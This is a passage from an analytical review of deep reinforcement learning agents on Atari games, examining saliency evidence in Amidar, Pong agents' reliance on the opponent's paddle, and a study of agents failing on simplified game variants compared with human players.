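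Variety alone doesn't explain the failure. There are 30 ways to remove one to four of the five enemies, compared with 100 ways to shift one enemy by 1 to 20 steps. Yet the benchmark agent for shifted enemies reached 74%. The failure may be due to an unlucky training run. In Toybox, one of ten Breakout agents trained with the same algorithm hardly ever scored. The figure could also be a misprint. Witty and colleagues don't discuss it, and training a few more agents from other seeds would show whether the result holds.

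Until someone does that, the 14% should not serve as a ceiling. If the main agent had kept only a fifth of its normal reward after the enemies disappeared, it would have beaten the benchmark while playing very badly.

### Saliency and distance

Atrey and colleagues used saliency maps to study the same question. They noticed that enemies close to the player tended to be more salient, and from this they hypothesized that the agent had learned to identify nearby enemies and could therefore avoid colliding with them.

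They first recorded 1,000 frames of one game and measured each enemy's distance from the player as the sum of the horizontal and vertical distances. They then regressed each enemy's saliency on its distance. Next, they moved salient enemies closer to the player or further away at each step and ran the regression again.

The table shows the correlations. A negative number means that closer enemies were more salient, as the hypothesis predicts. An asterisk marks a p-value below 0.05.

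| Enemy | Object saliency, observed | Object saliency, enemy moved | Blur saliency, observed | Blur saliency, enemy moved | Jacobian saliency, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.036 | −0.001 | −0.204* | −0.126* | −0.055 |
| 2 | −0.298 | 0.039 | −0.191* | 0.132 | −0.145* |
| 3 | 0.119* | −0.022 | −0.283* | −0.008 | −0.113* |
| 4 | −0.275* | −0.028 | −0.320* | 0.003 | −0.087* |
| 5 | 0.047 | −0.063 | −0.217* | 0.032 | −0.076* |

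Atrey and colleagues write that there is clearly no correlation between saliency and distance, but their results for object saliency, the method in the main text, include significant observed correlations for enemies 3 and 4. These have opposite signs, so together they hardly support the hypothesis, but they do contradict the claim of no correlation. For enemy 2, a correlation of −0.298 over 1,000 frames can't have the printed p-value of 0.35. A correlation of −0.0298 would have almost exactly that p-value, so the printed correlation is probably missing a zero.

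The results from the other two methods contradict the text more clearly. With blur saliency, all five observed correlations are significant and negative, and with Jacobian saliency, four of the five are. All of them are weak, and the strongest, −0.320, accounts for only about 10% of the variance. The p-values also treat successive frames as independent, as they do for the score.

The blur results could be an artifact of the method. The player is nearly always salient in Amidar, and a blur centred on a nearby enemy also covers part of the player, so closer enemies would look more salient even if the agent ignored them. Object saliency, which masks one object at a time, is less prone to this problem, and it shows no consistent pattern.

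When the researchers moved the enemies, the correlations disappeared except for enemy 1 with blur saliency. But these tests used much less data. The printed correlations and p-values for object saliency imply only about 110 to 150 observations for each of enemies 2 to 5, too few for a correlation weaker than about 0.16 to reach significance. For Jacobian saliency, every slope, correlation and p-value after the intervention is printed as zero. A p-value of zero would mean overwhelming evidence of a relationship, which contradicts a correlation of zero, so these can't be ordinary regression results, and perhaps the saliency never varied.

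A straight-line regression may also be the wrong test. An agent that avoids enemies needs to react when one is a few tiles away but can ignore the difference between far and very far. An enemy on the next line of the grid may also be close in pixels but far away along the track.

Most importantly, Atrey and colleagues measured only saliency, not avoidance. Their hypothesis includes a claim about behaviour, but they never checked whether the agent turned away from an enemy that they had moved closer. They could hardly have done so, because the enemies' positions follow a timetable, and a moved enemy would have jumped back before the agent had time to go anywhere.

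### Which strategy fits the evidence

The three studies tested different agents, so their results don't describe a single "Amidar agent". A route tied to familiar screens best explains the behavior of Witty and colleagues' DQN, which clearly responded to the picture but failed after harmless changes to it. Tosch and colleagues' A2C agent probably relied on the enemies' usual paths too, but the evidence is weaker because of the jump and the missing benchmark. Atrey and colleagues' regressions remove one argument for avoidance but give little reason to reject it.

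These results don't show that the agents ignored the enemies. The enemies move on a schedule, so their positions indicate how much time has passed. An agent could use them to keep its place on a route, much as it might use the displayed score. Such an agent would depend heavily on seeing the enemies but would still walk into one that was off schedule. It might even play worse with fewer enemies on the board, which an agent that avoided them should not.

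Tests in other games have had mixed results. In *Towards Better Interpretability in Deep Q-Networks* (2018), Annasamy and Sycara found that their Ms. Pac-Man agent was extremely confident in its first moves and walked past an added pellet. They concluded that it does not really model how objects interact. In *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* (2019), Mott and colleagues added a new enemy fish to a game, and their agent moved towards it, fired and turned away. That agent had a built-in attention mechanism, which may or may not explain its response.

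### Pigs and paint rollers

The newest Amidar results come from Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*. They changed how the original game draws its characters but not its rules. In one version the enemies look like pigs, and in the other the player looks like a paint roller. Besides ordinary agents, they trained agents on simplified pictures. A "binary mask" shows every object as a white box, while "planes" give the network a separate picture for each type of object. Each reported score is the average of the middle half of the scores from 30 games, ten from each of three seeds.

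| Agent | Normal game | Enemies as pigs | Player as roller |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary picture | 565 | 555 | 150 |
| DQN, ordinary picture | 389 | 314 | 71 |
| PPO, binary mask | 520 | 531 | 541 |
| PPO, planes | 526 | 108 | 527 |

The ordinary PPO agents barely reacted to the pigs but lost almost three quarters of their score when the player looked different, so they evidently need to recognise the player's figure. Their weak reaction to the pigs does not show whether they avoid enemies, because an agent that avoids anything moving on the lines would react the same way as one that ignores enemies.

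The result for agents that take planes as input is more revealing. Turning the enemies into pigs presumably moves them to a different plane and leaves their usual plane empty. The enemies still move on the same schedule, so an agent that ignored them should have been unaffected, but these agents lost about 80% of their score. Either they relied on seeing the enemies, whether to avoid them or to time their own moves, or objects in an unfamiliar plane disrupted the network.

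Blüml and colleagues also tested the agents with a 25% chance at each step that the game would repeat the previous action, which would soon make a fixed list of moves mistimed. The ordinary PPO agents scored 566, the same as without the repeats. But they had trained with repeats, so this result isn't evidence about agents that trained in a fully predictable game, such as those in the earlier studies.

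A search found no study since 2019 that changes how the enemies move and tests a frozen agent. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* has a larger collection of altered games, but only three changes for Amidar: the pigs, the roller and unlimited lives. Delfosse and colleagues offer no Amidar changes for JAXtari so far. Toybox already has the movement rules, so a decisive test there could be small. The test would use a junction where the agent always turns left, and would switch the enemies to a rule that depends on their current position. One set of games would place an enemy a few tiles down the left branch, and a second set would place it the same distance down the right branch. An agent that avoids enemies should turn right, or wait, only in the first set. If the agent goes left in both sets, it is following its route.

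## Pong: does the agent follow the ball or the opponent's paddle?

In Amidar, the enemies' timetable makes two different strategies look alike. Pong has a similar problem, because the built-in opponent follows the ball.

In Pong, the agent controls the right paddle and the game controls the left one. A player wins a point when the ball gets past the other paddle, and play ends when one side has 21 points. Researchers report the agent's points minus the opponent's, so scores run from −21 to 21.

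According to Blüml and colleagues, the opponent's paddle moves down when the ball is below it and up when the ball is above it. An agent could therefore return the ball by watching the ball or by matching the height of the opponent's paddle.

### How good a cue the opponent is

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, measured the correlation between the ball's height and the height of the opponent's paddle. They let an agent play at random for 100,000 frames and recorded the positions every ten frames. The two heights had a Pearson correlation of 0.996, a Spearman rank correlation of 0.995 and a Kendall rank correlation of 0.964.

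The paper gives a vertical range of 156 pixels and a paddle height of 16. If the ball's heights are spread evenly over that range, their standard deviation is 156/√12 ≈ 45 pixels. With a correlation of 0.996, predicting the ball's height from that of the opponent's paddle leaves a typical error of 45 × √(1 − 0.996²) ≈ 4 pixels. A paddle reaches 8 pixels above and below its centre, so an agent that copied the opponent would usually hit the ball.

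It could also use a mixture of the two cues. Suppose the agent aims its paddle at the height

p = (1 − w) · b + w · o

where b is the ball's height, o is the opponent's, and w is a weight between 0 (only the ball matters) and 1 (only the opponent matters). Ignoring the size of the ball, the agent misses when w · |o − b| is more than 8 pixels. With a gap of about 4 pixels, it hits the ball whatever w is. Ordinary games therefore give training little reason to prefer the ball.

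The correlation comes from games played by a random player, which loses almost every point. A trained agent wins points with shots the opponent can't reach, so the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle probably agree less in its games. This matters mostly while the ball is moving towards the opponent, because when the ball is coming towards the agent, the opponent has usually just hit it, so the ball and paddle start out at the same height.

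### The earlier account: a memorised winning shot

A 2018 explanation of how an agent played Pong involved neither the ball nor the opponent's paddle. Greydanus and colleagues studied an A3C agent that beat its opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a "kill shot" the opponent could not return. After watching it play, they first thought it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed at the top.

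The blur maps changed the researchers' view of the agent's strategy. While the agent was positioning itself for the shot, little was salient except its own paddle. After the shot, the saliency centred on the ball. The researchers reasoned that the ball and the opponent move deterministically and so need little attention from frame to frame. They thought the agent had learned a precise series of actions that almost guaranteed a point, and had overfitted to this particular opponent.

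This guess is reasonable, but it was not tested by changing anything in the game. Under any strategy, an agent needs to know where its own paddle is to tell whether to move up or down. Determinism makes the ball's path predictable, but a player still has to find out which path the ball is on. The agent's memory layer may have supplied that information, and using it would still be a way of following the ball.

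Forcing the agent to make a few random moves in the middle of a rally would help distinguish these possibilities. An agent that replays a fixed series of actions should then miss, while one that remembers the ball's path should correct its position.

The agents in the 2024 study are very unlikely to have relied on a fixed series of actions, because they trained with a 25% chance of repeated actions and still won comfortably.

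### A decision tree that used the wrong paddle

Delfosse and colleagues found the opponent cue by building an agent whose decisions a person can read. They call the design a Successive Concept Bottleneck Agent, or SCoBot. It works in stages:

1. Software lists the objects on the screen with properties such as position, previous position, size and colour.
2. Fixed formulas turn the list into relations, such as the vertical distance between two objects or an object's speed.
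3. A small neural network learns with PPO to choose actions from these numbers.
4. An algorithm called VIPER fits a decision tree that imitates the network. The tree then plays the game.

A decision tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether one distance is more than 15 pixels, and ends in an action. For any moment in a game, a reader can follow the questions that led to the move.

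In the Pong state the researchers show, the tree chose its move based on the vertical distance between the two paddles. They took this to mean that the agent largely ignored the ball. They looked closely at the opponent's movement only after this, and noticed that it follows the ball with a small delay.

One path through a tree shows what the agent used at that moment. Other branches could still depend on the ball, so the researchers treated the tree as a hypothesis about the agent's general strategy, which they then tested.

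They also suggest that agents might learn to follow the opponent's paddle because the ball flickers on the screen, which makes the paddle a more reliable cue. The flicker could well affect an agent that learns from pictures. It is less clear why it would affect the tree agents, which got object positions from the console's memory rather than the screen.

### Hiding the opponent

In the NoEnemy variant, the opponent is invisible but keeps playing, and the ball still bounces off its paddle. For an agent that receives the screen image, this amounts to a pixel perturbation, since the game runs as before.

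An agent that follows the ball should play NoEnemy about as well as normal Pong, while one that relies on the opponent should start missing the ball. Delfosse and colleagues tested agents that had trained on normal Pong for 20 million frames, with no further training and three seeds for each kind of agent. The paper lists the scores for normal Pong in its appendix and presents the NoEnemy results in a bar chart and a description in the text.

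| Player | Normal Pong | NoEnemy |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, screen image | 16.4 ± 1.5 | about the level of random play |
| Decision tree, all objects | 17.2 ± 1.9 | about the level of random play |
| Decision tree, opponent left out of its input | 17.5 ± 1.8 | still plays successfully |
| Random play | −20.7 | |
| Human reference | 14.6 | |

The fall is the largest possible. DQN agents with two different kinds of activation function had a similar drop, so the effect was not specific to PPO.

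Saliency maps for the PPO and DQN agents had not shown that an agent would fail to return the ball at all when the opponent was out of view. The maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, so they were not exactly wrong, but a person who saw them would naturally assume that the agent watched the ball to return it and the opponent to get the ball past it.

The score also shows that the agent fails to return the ball, because a player in Pong loses a point only by missing. An agent that could no longer hit its winning shot but kept returning the ball would have longer rallies, and it would not lose 21 points in a row.

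### An agent that never receives the opponent's position

The third row of the table shows the result of an attempted fix. Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the list of objects and trained new agents, which therefore could not base decisions on it. They also removed some other items they considered unimportant, such as colours. The new agents scored 17.5 in the normal game, almost the same as the agents that received everything.

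This rules out one innocent explanation of the NoEnemy result, that nobody could play well without seeing where the opponent is and aiming away from it. According to Delfosse and colleagues, returning steep shots is enough, because the opponent has difficulty catching them.

The success of these agents on NoEnemy adds little evidence beyond their score of 17.5 in normal Pong. The hidden opponent plays exactly as before, and the agents never received its position in either game, so their input is the same in both. Apart from chance, their scores had to be the same too.

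The repair also doesn't explain why the original agents failed. The opponent had always been in their input, so removing it could have disrupted them for reasons unrelated to their strategy. A picture-based agent trained with the opponent hidden would have been a closer comparison for the PPO agents, but the paper reports none.

Delfosse and colleagues also gave a tree-type agent extra reward for keeping its paddle close to the ball's height, and observed that it did not rely on the opponent. They had added this reward because points are rare early in training. A random player scores about once every 2,230 steps, while an agent just starting to learn with the extra reward hit a winning shot about every 820 steps. The shortcut therefore depends on what training rewards, and a fairly small hint in favour of the ball seems to be enough to prevent it.

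### Freezing the opponent

The other variant, LazyEnemy, leaves the opponent visible but stops it from following the ball on its way to the agent. The HackAtari paper by Delfosse and colleagues explains how to do this by overwriting the console's memory during play:

1. At each step, the software compares the ball's horizontal position with its position one step earlier.
2. If the ball is moving towards the agent, the software writes the opponent's old height, the one it had when it hit the ball, into byte 21, which controls the paddle.
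3. The game draws the paddle at that height. If the game's own rule moves the paddle, the next write puts it back.
4. When the agent returns the ball, the direction reverses and the software stops writing. The opponent then follows the ball as usual.

The 2025 version by Blüml and colleagues reads the direction from the memory cell that stores the ball's horizontal speed. Its effect on the opponent's height y is

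y(t) = y(t − 1) if v(t) > 0, and the game's usual rule otherwise

where v is the horizontal speed and a positive value means that the ball is heading for the agent.

Moving the opponent's paddle while the ball is heading toward the agent doesn't change the ball's path. The opponent can only touch the ball on its own side of the screen, so its position doesn't matter until the agent has hit the ball back. An agent that follows the ball can ignore the change until then.

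If anything, LazyEnemy makes the game easier. The opponent is normally level with the ball when the agent hits it, but in LazyEnemy it may be far away and have to catch up.

The HackAtari paper tested PPO agents trained for 10 million frames, again with three seeds. They scored 16.0 on normal Pong and −12.6 on LazyEnemy. Agents trained on LazyEnemy from the start scored 18.1 on it, so the standard network can learn the altered game, and the original agents' low score does not come from a harder task. The few people who tried both versions did about equally badly at each, scoring −13.7 and −12.2.

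### Different agents, different results

Blüml and colleagues repeated the LazyEnemy test in 2025 with more algorithms. Most of their agents had trained for 200 million frames, ten times as long as those in the NoEnemy test. The scores in the table are averages of the middle half of the results. The last two columns give the approximate share of points the agent won, calculated from the scores by assuming that every game went to 21 points.

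| Agent | Normal score | LazyEnemy score | Points won, normal | Points won, LazyEnemy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 | 91% | 22% |
| M-DQN | 20 | −16 | 95% | 19% |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 | 91% | 13% |
| C51 | 5 | −13 | 57% | 28% |
| PPO | 18 | −15 | 88% | 22% |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 | 64% | 58% |
| PPO, object masks | 18 | 12 | 88% | 70% |
| PPO, binary masks | 19 | 12 | 91% | 70% |

M-DQN, i-DQN and C51 are later variants of DQN. IMPALA is an algorithm that collects experience from many copies of the game at once. The last two rows show agents that received simplified pictures with the background removed.

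The agents in the first five rows won most points in the normal game and lost most points when the opponent stood still, which confirms the earlier result.

The other three rows do not fit this pattern. The IMPALA agents lost only three points, and the 95% confidence intervals for their two scores overlap (7 to 11 in the normal game and 1 to 10 in LazyEnemy). The agents with masked pictures got somewhat worse but still won easily. Many deep and symbolic agents learn to rely on the opponent's position, but some deep agents in the table apparently don't, or do so much less. The claim in Blüml and colleagues' introduction that deep and symbolic agents learn to rely on it is therefore too broad.

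It is unclear why IMPALA didn't collapse. Its modest normal score isn't enough to explain it, because C51's was even lower and C51 still collapsed. Blüml and colleagues think the way IMPALA collects data and updates its network may help. Its larger network may also help. The paper's main text says only IMPALA had that network, but the appendix says the researchers' own PPO agents used the same style of convolutional layers. If the appendix is right, those layers can't be the whole reason, because the PPO agents fell to −15.

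The masks' effect is also puzzling, because Pong's background is almost empty and removing it hardly changes what an agent can see. The masked agents had trained for only 40 million frames, and perhaps the shortcut gets stronger with more training. But the PPO agents in the HackAtari paper scored −12.6 after just 10 million frames, so short training does not prevent the shortcut. A sensible next step would be to train an ordinary and a masked agent for the same number of frames, with the same network and more than three seeds.

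### How much reliance a missed ball shows

The formula for a mixed strategy helps interpret these scores. When a ball arrives at height 100, the opponent might be at 104 in the normal game. In LazyEnemy, it might still be at 140, where it hit the ball. The table shows how far the agent's paddle ends up from the ball for different weights on the opponent.

| Weight on the opponent, w | Normal game | LazyEnemy |
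|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 pixels, hit | 0 pixels, hit |
| 0.1 | 0.4 pixels, hit | 4 pixels, hit |
| 0.5 | 2 pixels, hit | 20 pixels, miss |
| 1 | 4 pixels, hit | 40 pixels, miss |

With a gap of 40 pixels, any weight on the opponent's paddle above 8/40 = 0.2 leads to a miss. An agent that relied mostly on the ball but gave the opponent a weight of 0.3 would lose this point, as would one that copied the opponent exactly. The scores show that many agents give the opponent's paddle enough weight to cause misses, but not that they ignore the ball. The HackAtari paper's claim that agents learn to follow the enemy "instead of the ball" goes further than this evidence.

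The formula may also explain why most agents still won between a tenth and a third of the points in LazyEnemy, whereas a random player wins about 2%. After a flat shot, the ball arrives at nearly the height where the opponent hit it, so even an agent that copies the frozen paddle's height will return the ball. Only angled shots should cause misses, and the agent's paddle should miss on the side where the opponent's paddle is. Neither paper reports whether this happens, but recorded games of LazyEnemy would be enough to check.

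### What else could explain the falls

Hiding the opponent and freezing it have different weaknesses as tests.

NoEnemy removes a cue, but it also produces a screen with only one paddle, which never occurs in normal play. A network may respond unpredictably to that screen, whatever strategy it has learned. The tree agents have a related problem. If a formula needs the distance between the two paddles and one is missing, the software has to supply some number instead. The tree then acts on a wrong distance, which is not quite the same as having no information. Still, the tree visibly used that distance, so its failure is what the researchers would expect from their reading of it.

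In LazyEnemy, both paddles and the ball are visible and look normal, so an agent that only needs to see all three should still play well. Their positions are an unfamiliar combination, though, because in normal games the opponent is rarely far above or below the ball when the ball is close to the agent. The edit also changes how the opponent plays after the agent returns the ball. A shot that always beat the usual opponent might not beat one that starts from a different position, so the agent could lose some points it used to win, but this wouldn't make it miss the ball.

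The PPO agents' performance collapsed both when the opponent's paddle was removed (NoEnemy) and when it was motionless (LazyEnemy). The best explanation is that these agents rely on the opponent's position, because that accounts for both results without a separate cause for each. For IMPALA and the masked agents, these studies include only LazyEnemy results. A NoEnemy test would show whether those agents can play well without the opponent's paddle.

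### Tests that would separate the cues

The most direct experiment would move the opponent's paddle without changing the ball's path. A researcher could save a game when the ball is halfway to the agent and make several copies. In each copy, software would hold the opponent's paddle at a different height by writing to byte 21 at every step until the ball arrives. The researcher would measure the height of the agent's paddle at that moment.

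If the opponent's paddle is 40 pixels lower in one copy than in another, an agent that follows only the ball puts its own paddle in the same place in both, while an agent that copies the opponent puts it 40 pixels lower. A shift of 12 pixels would mean a weight w of 0.3. This gives an estimate of w for each agent, which can't be obtained from a score. Small shifts of the opponent's paddle would keep the picture close to what the agent saw in training.

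LazyEnemy is a rough version of this experiment. The opponent's last hit determines where its paddle stands, so the researcher can't control the size of the gap.

Another option is the reverse of NoEnemy: hide the ball and leave the opponent visible and playing normally. An agent that depends on the ball should fail, and one that copies the opponent should keep returning the ball. An agent that kept returning an invisible ball despite the unfamiliar picture would almost certainly be using the opponent. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the agent might be responding as it does between points, when there is no ball.

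The ball would have to stay hidden for whole rallies, because an agent with a memory layer, like the one Greydanus and colleagues studied, could otherwise rely on what it saw before the ball disappeared. The experiment would also test their account that the agent plays a memorised series of actions. If it does, it should win its usual points with either the ball or the opponent hidden.

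## Simplified games: agents and people compared

Freezing the opponent's paddle makes Pong no harder for a person, so added difficulty cannot explain why an agent's performance collapses. In May 2025, Blüml and colleagues applied the same reasoning to 17 Atari games. They altered the games in ways that should not make them harder, tested agents that had trained only on the originals, and paid people to play both versions.

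### Why make a game easier

Earlier tests had mostly made games harder. *Generalization and Regularization in DQN* (Farebrother, Machado and Bowling, 2018) tested DQN agents on harder modes of their training games, and the agents' skill did not carry over. But people also score lower when a game gets harder. An agent may have learned exactly what the original game requires and still not be quick or precise enough for the harder version.

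The simplification argument tries to remove this excuse:

1. A trained agent scores lower after a change to the game.
2. People who learned the original game do at least as well after the same change, so the game has not become harder.
3. The fall must therefore come from how the agent plays.
4. An agent that had learned what the game requires would have kept its score. This one must have learned something else that happened to work in training.

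Blüml and colleagues call a change a simplification if people maintain or improve their scores under it. They conclude that their agents rely on shortcuts, "selecting the right actions for the wrong reasons". The first three steps depend mostly on careful measurement, but one could dispute the fourth even if every measurement were perfect.

### Freeway with stopped cars

In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road and can only move it up, move it down or wait. A car that hits the chicken knocks it back and stops it from moving for a few seconds. In one altered version, the cars stand still, which makes crossing trivial. Another, called "stop all cars edge", presumably parks them at the edge of the screen.

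| Player | Normal game | Cars stopped | Cars stopped, "edge" version |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 27 | 0 | 6 |
| C51 | 32 | 0 | 34 |
| i-DQN | 33 | 0 | 0 |
| M-DQN | 34 | 0.4 | 40 |
| PPO | 31 | 8 | 39 |
| IMPALA | 33 | 35 | 11 |
| People | 18 | 36 | not tested |
| Random play | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

People doubled their score when the cars stopped. But four of the six kinds of agent hardly crossed the road, even though holding the joystick up would probably have got them across.

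A likely explanation is that the agents were waiting for the stopped cars to move. In the normal game, it makes sense to wait for a car near the chicken's path because it soon moves on, but an agent that waits for a stopped car will wait until the game ends. This would also explain why M-DQN and PPO did so well in the "edge" version, where there would be no car nearby to wait for. Confirming this would require a record of where the chicken stood, which the published scores don't provide.

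The IMPALA agents did the opposite, crossing easily in the first version and struggling in the second. They may have learned a different rule, or the two results may have been swapped, since the researchers tested IMPALA on a separate computer with different software.

### Kangaroo without dangers

In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo climbs towards her joey while monkeys attack her and throw coconuts. She scores points by punching monkeys, collecting fruit and reaching the joey. The altered game has no monkeys or coconuts, so she can walk to the joey safely.

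Without the dangers, people's average score rose from 460 points to 2,431. The agents had scored between 6,244 and 14,269 in the normal game, but none averaged more than 81 in the simplified one, where PPO and IMPALA scored nothing.

Blüml and colleagues write that agents in this game prioritise killing enemies over rescuing the joey. If so, the change removed the agents' main source of points. The agents' scores also show that they collected almost no fruit and almost never reached the joey, although nothing blocked them.

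"Shortcut" may not be the right word for this. The training software rewarded every increase in the score, and punching monkeys increased it. An agent that stays near the monkeys has learned to do what training rewarded, even though a person would see the game as having a different goal. Counting where points came from in normal games would show how much the agents depended on monkeys.

### How the study measured performance

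The study included the six deep-learning algorithms in the Freeway table and several kinds of agent that receive information about objects instead of the ordinary picture, including SCoBots, the decision-tree agents that had revealed the opponent cue in Pong. Most of the agents came from public collections or earlier projects, but the researchers trained the PPO agents themselves. The deep-learning agents had trained for 200 million frames, about 39 days of play at 60 frames per second.

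Each kind of agent had three seeds. The appendix gives ten games per seed, or 30 in total for each version of a game, while the caption of the main chart gives 30 games for each trained agent. The number of variations also differs, with 30 in the main text but 32 in the chart's caption and the full list.

Atari games award points on very different scales, so the researchers converted each score A into a human-normalised score:

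HNS = (A − R) / |H − R|

R is the score of random play and H is the score of a professional games tester. A value of 0 means the agent plays no better than chance, and 1 means it matches the tester. The published values for Kangaroo are R = 52 and H = 3,035, so the PPO agents' score of 13,525 becomes (13,525 − 52) / (3,035 − 52) = 4.5. The tester played only the original games, so H stays the same for an altered game.

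To combine results, the researchers used the interquartile mean, which is the average of the middle half. If n scores are in ascending order and n is divisible by four, it is

IQM = (2/n) Σ x_i, with i running from n/4 + 1 to 3n/4

For the invented scores 0, 0, 10, 12, 14, 16, 20 and 100, the ordinary mean is 21.5. The interquartile mean, which drops the two lowest and two highest scores, is 13. One lucky game therefore has little influence on it, but it can also hide a complete failure in fewer than a quarter of the results.

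A third formula compares the two versions of a game:

PC = [(M_altered − R_altered) − (M_original − R_original)] / |M_original − R_original|

M is the player's score, and R is again the score of random play, measured separately in each version. A performance change (PC) of −100% means the player has lost its whole advantage over random play.

### Results

Every kind of agent did worse overall on the altered games. The SCoBots' human-normalised score fell the least, by about 20%. The IMPALA agents still scored above the professional tester on average.

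Blüml and colleagues chose one variation of each of 15 games for people to play as well. These are the scores before and after the change:

| Game and change | People | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar, player looks like a paint roller | 115 → 360 | 1,052 → 271 | 1,215 → 205 |
| Asterix, Obelix version | 1,358 → 20,384 | 8,588 → 5,594 | 3,543 → 240,218 |
| Bank Heist, two police cars | 269 → 242 | 1,062 → 0 | 388 → 0 |
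| Bowling, "top pins" | 110 → 192 | 67 → 80 | 45 → 62 |
| Boxing, player is red | −3 → −1 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 |
| Breakout, paddle and ball are red | 8 → 10 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
| Freeway, cars stopped | 18 → 36 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 |
| Frostbite, ice floes still and in line | 1,373 → 7,540 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 |
| Kangaroo, no dangers | 460 → 2,431 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 997 → 674 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 |
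| Pong, opponent freezes | −15 → −12 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| River Raid, restricted firing | 2,407 → 13,223 | 16,186 → 933 | 17,421 → 1,656 |
| Seaquest, no enemies | 2,626 → 12,192 | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 |
| Space Invaders, shields shifted | 238 → 287 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
| Star Gunner, no mountains | 2,436 → 2,937 | 29,288 → 15,781 | 166,881 → 171,169 |

The IMPALA agents lost more than half of their performance in 10 of the 15 games, as measured by the performance-change formula, and the other deep-learning agents generally did worse. The SCoBots lost less than 30% in 9 of the 15. Recolouring objects had little effect on agents that receive objects rather than a picture, but most gameplay changes still caused large drops in performance.

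These percentages can mislead because an altered game can offer a different number of points. If the PPO agents had matched people's score of 2,431 in Kangaroo without dangers, their performance change would still have been −82%, because they scored so much higher in the original game. The same problem arises in Seaquest, where shooting enemies is a major source of points.

In Asterix, by contrast, raw scores understate the agents' decline. Random play earns about nine times as much in the Obelix version as in the normal game, so each success is evidently worth more. The PPO agents' score fell from 8,588 to 5,594, which is a drop from 39 times the score of random play to less than three times. The more generous scoring also explains part of people's fifteenfold improvement.

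In Bowling, the IMPALA agents' score rose, but the formula gives a loss of more than half because random play improved by more. The baseline looks wrong, since the study gives 63 for random play in normal Bowling and the earlier published figure is 23. The PPO agents have the same score and confidence interval in another Bowling variation, so the 63 may be a copying error.

Some agents scored much higher in simplified games. When the flying enemies in Star Gunner stopped moving, the DQN agents' score rose from 59,269 to 235,031 and the IMPALA agents' from 166,881 to 878,106, although the PPO agents' fell from 29,288 to 4,244. In Fishing Derby, moving the fish to different sides severely reduced the scores of four of the six algorithms but affected IMPALA and i-DQN much less. The paper's claim that agents "systematically" fail on simplifications is therefore too strong, but large drops in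 score were very common.

### How people played

The researchers recruited players through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. Each person played only one game, in three stages:

1. 10 to 15 minutes of practice on the original
2. 15 minutes on the original, for the first score
3. 15 minutes on the altered game, for the second score

Participants received £7 plus a bonus of up to £3 based on their scores. The final analysis included 128 of the 160 people who finished, with an average age of 33. The researchers excluded people who had technical problems or had clearly stopped playing. Elsewhere the paper mentions 134 randomly selected users, at least eight per game, but does not explain the difference.

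People improved in 13 of the 15 games. In Bank Heist, their average score fell slightly. The change to that game was not purely a simplification, because it added police cars that constantly chase the player as well as increasing the reward for robbing a bank.

Human players' average score in Ms. Pac-Man fell by a third. Blüml and colleagues suggest that people were tired, because most players' scores had already dropped slightly between practice and the first test. They also suggest that people may have learned a safe path through the first maze that did not work in the second. This explanation is much like the one for an agent that repeats a learned route, so failure in a new maze is not unique to agents.

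The researchers still conclude that all 15 changes are simplifications. By their own definition, the Ms. Pac-Man change does not qualify, and Bank Heist is doubtful. The evidence for some other games is also weak. The 95% confidence intervals for people's scores on the two versions overlap in all but six games: Asterix, Bowling, Freeway, Kangaroo, River Raid and Seaquest. This comparison is somewhat too strict, because the same people played both versions, so a test of each person's improvement would be more sensitive. But with about eight people per game, a small average gain is little evidence that the change made the game easier.

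### Is the comparison fair?

People could learn while they played the altered game, but the agents couldn't because their networks were frozen. A person's score summarised all their games within the 15 minutes, so someone who failed at first and then worked out what had changed could still do well. The fairest comparison would use people's scores from their first game after the change. The researchers could probably calculate these scores, because their website recorded every action and reward.

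People also always played the altered game last. By then they had practised the original for about half an hour, so some of their improvement may have come from that practice. A control group that played the original in all three stages would have shown how much of it did. The participants knew to expect changes because the consent form described the study as being about unknown changes to well-known games.

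Letting only people learn is a serious flaw if the aim is to show that people adapt immediately and agents don't. It matters less if the aim is only to show that a change did not make a game harder. The Freeway and Kangaroo results are convincing on that point even without a control group, since nobody would expect stopped cars or missing monkeys to make those games harder.

Giving the agents 15 minutes to learn would not have made the comparison fair either. That is 54,000 frames, compared with the 200 million they had trained on, and standard training would hardly change the network in that time. People do adapt faster, but learning quickly in a new game is a different ability from having learned the right strategy in the old one, and the study's human scores reflect both.

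People and agents also started from very different levels. In the original Boxing, people scored about −3, slightly worse than random play, so they had little skill to lose. The PPO agents scored 99, close to the maximum. When the player's boxer was changed to red, both groups scored about −1. In percentage terms, people improved and the agents dropped sharply, although neither group could play the altered game.

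A colour change may also be harder for agents than for people, because standard agents receive a grey picture. A red boxer on a green background is obvious to a person, but the two colours can become very similar shades of grey. The usual conversion formula makes even the brightest pure red only about 30% as bright as white. The game would then be harder for the network but not for people, and step 2 of the simplification argument would not support the conclusion. Training an agent on the recoloured game would show whether the grey picture still contains enough detail for the network to play.

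### A shortcut or an unfamiliar situation

Even if the altered game is easier in every respect, it is still new to the agent. The agent's drop in performance could mean that it had learned a shortcut, as Blüml and colleagues believe, or only that neural networks behave unpredictably in situations unlike those in training.

Their case is strongest where the agents coped with some changes but not others. In Freeway, the PPO agents scored 39 when the cars stood at the edge but only 8 when they stood elsewhere. In Breakout, they scored 413 with all the bricks coloured red, slightly more than the usual 391, but only 4 with a red paddle and ball. The agents failed when particular things changed, not at every unfamiliar picture, which is what one would expect if their play depended on those things in a narrow way.

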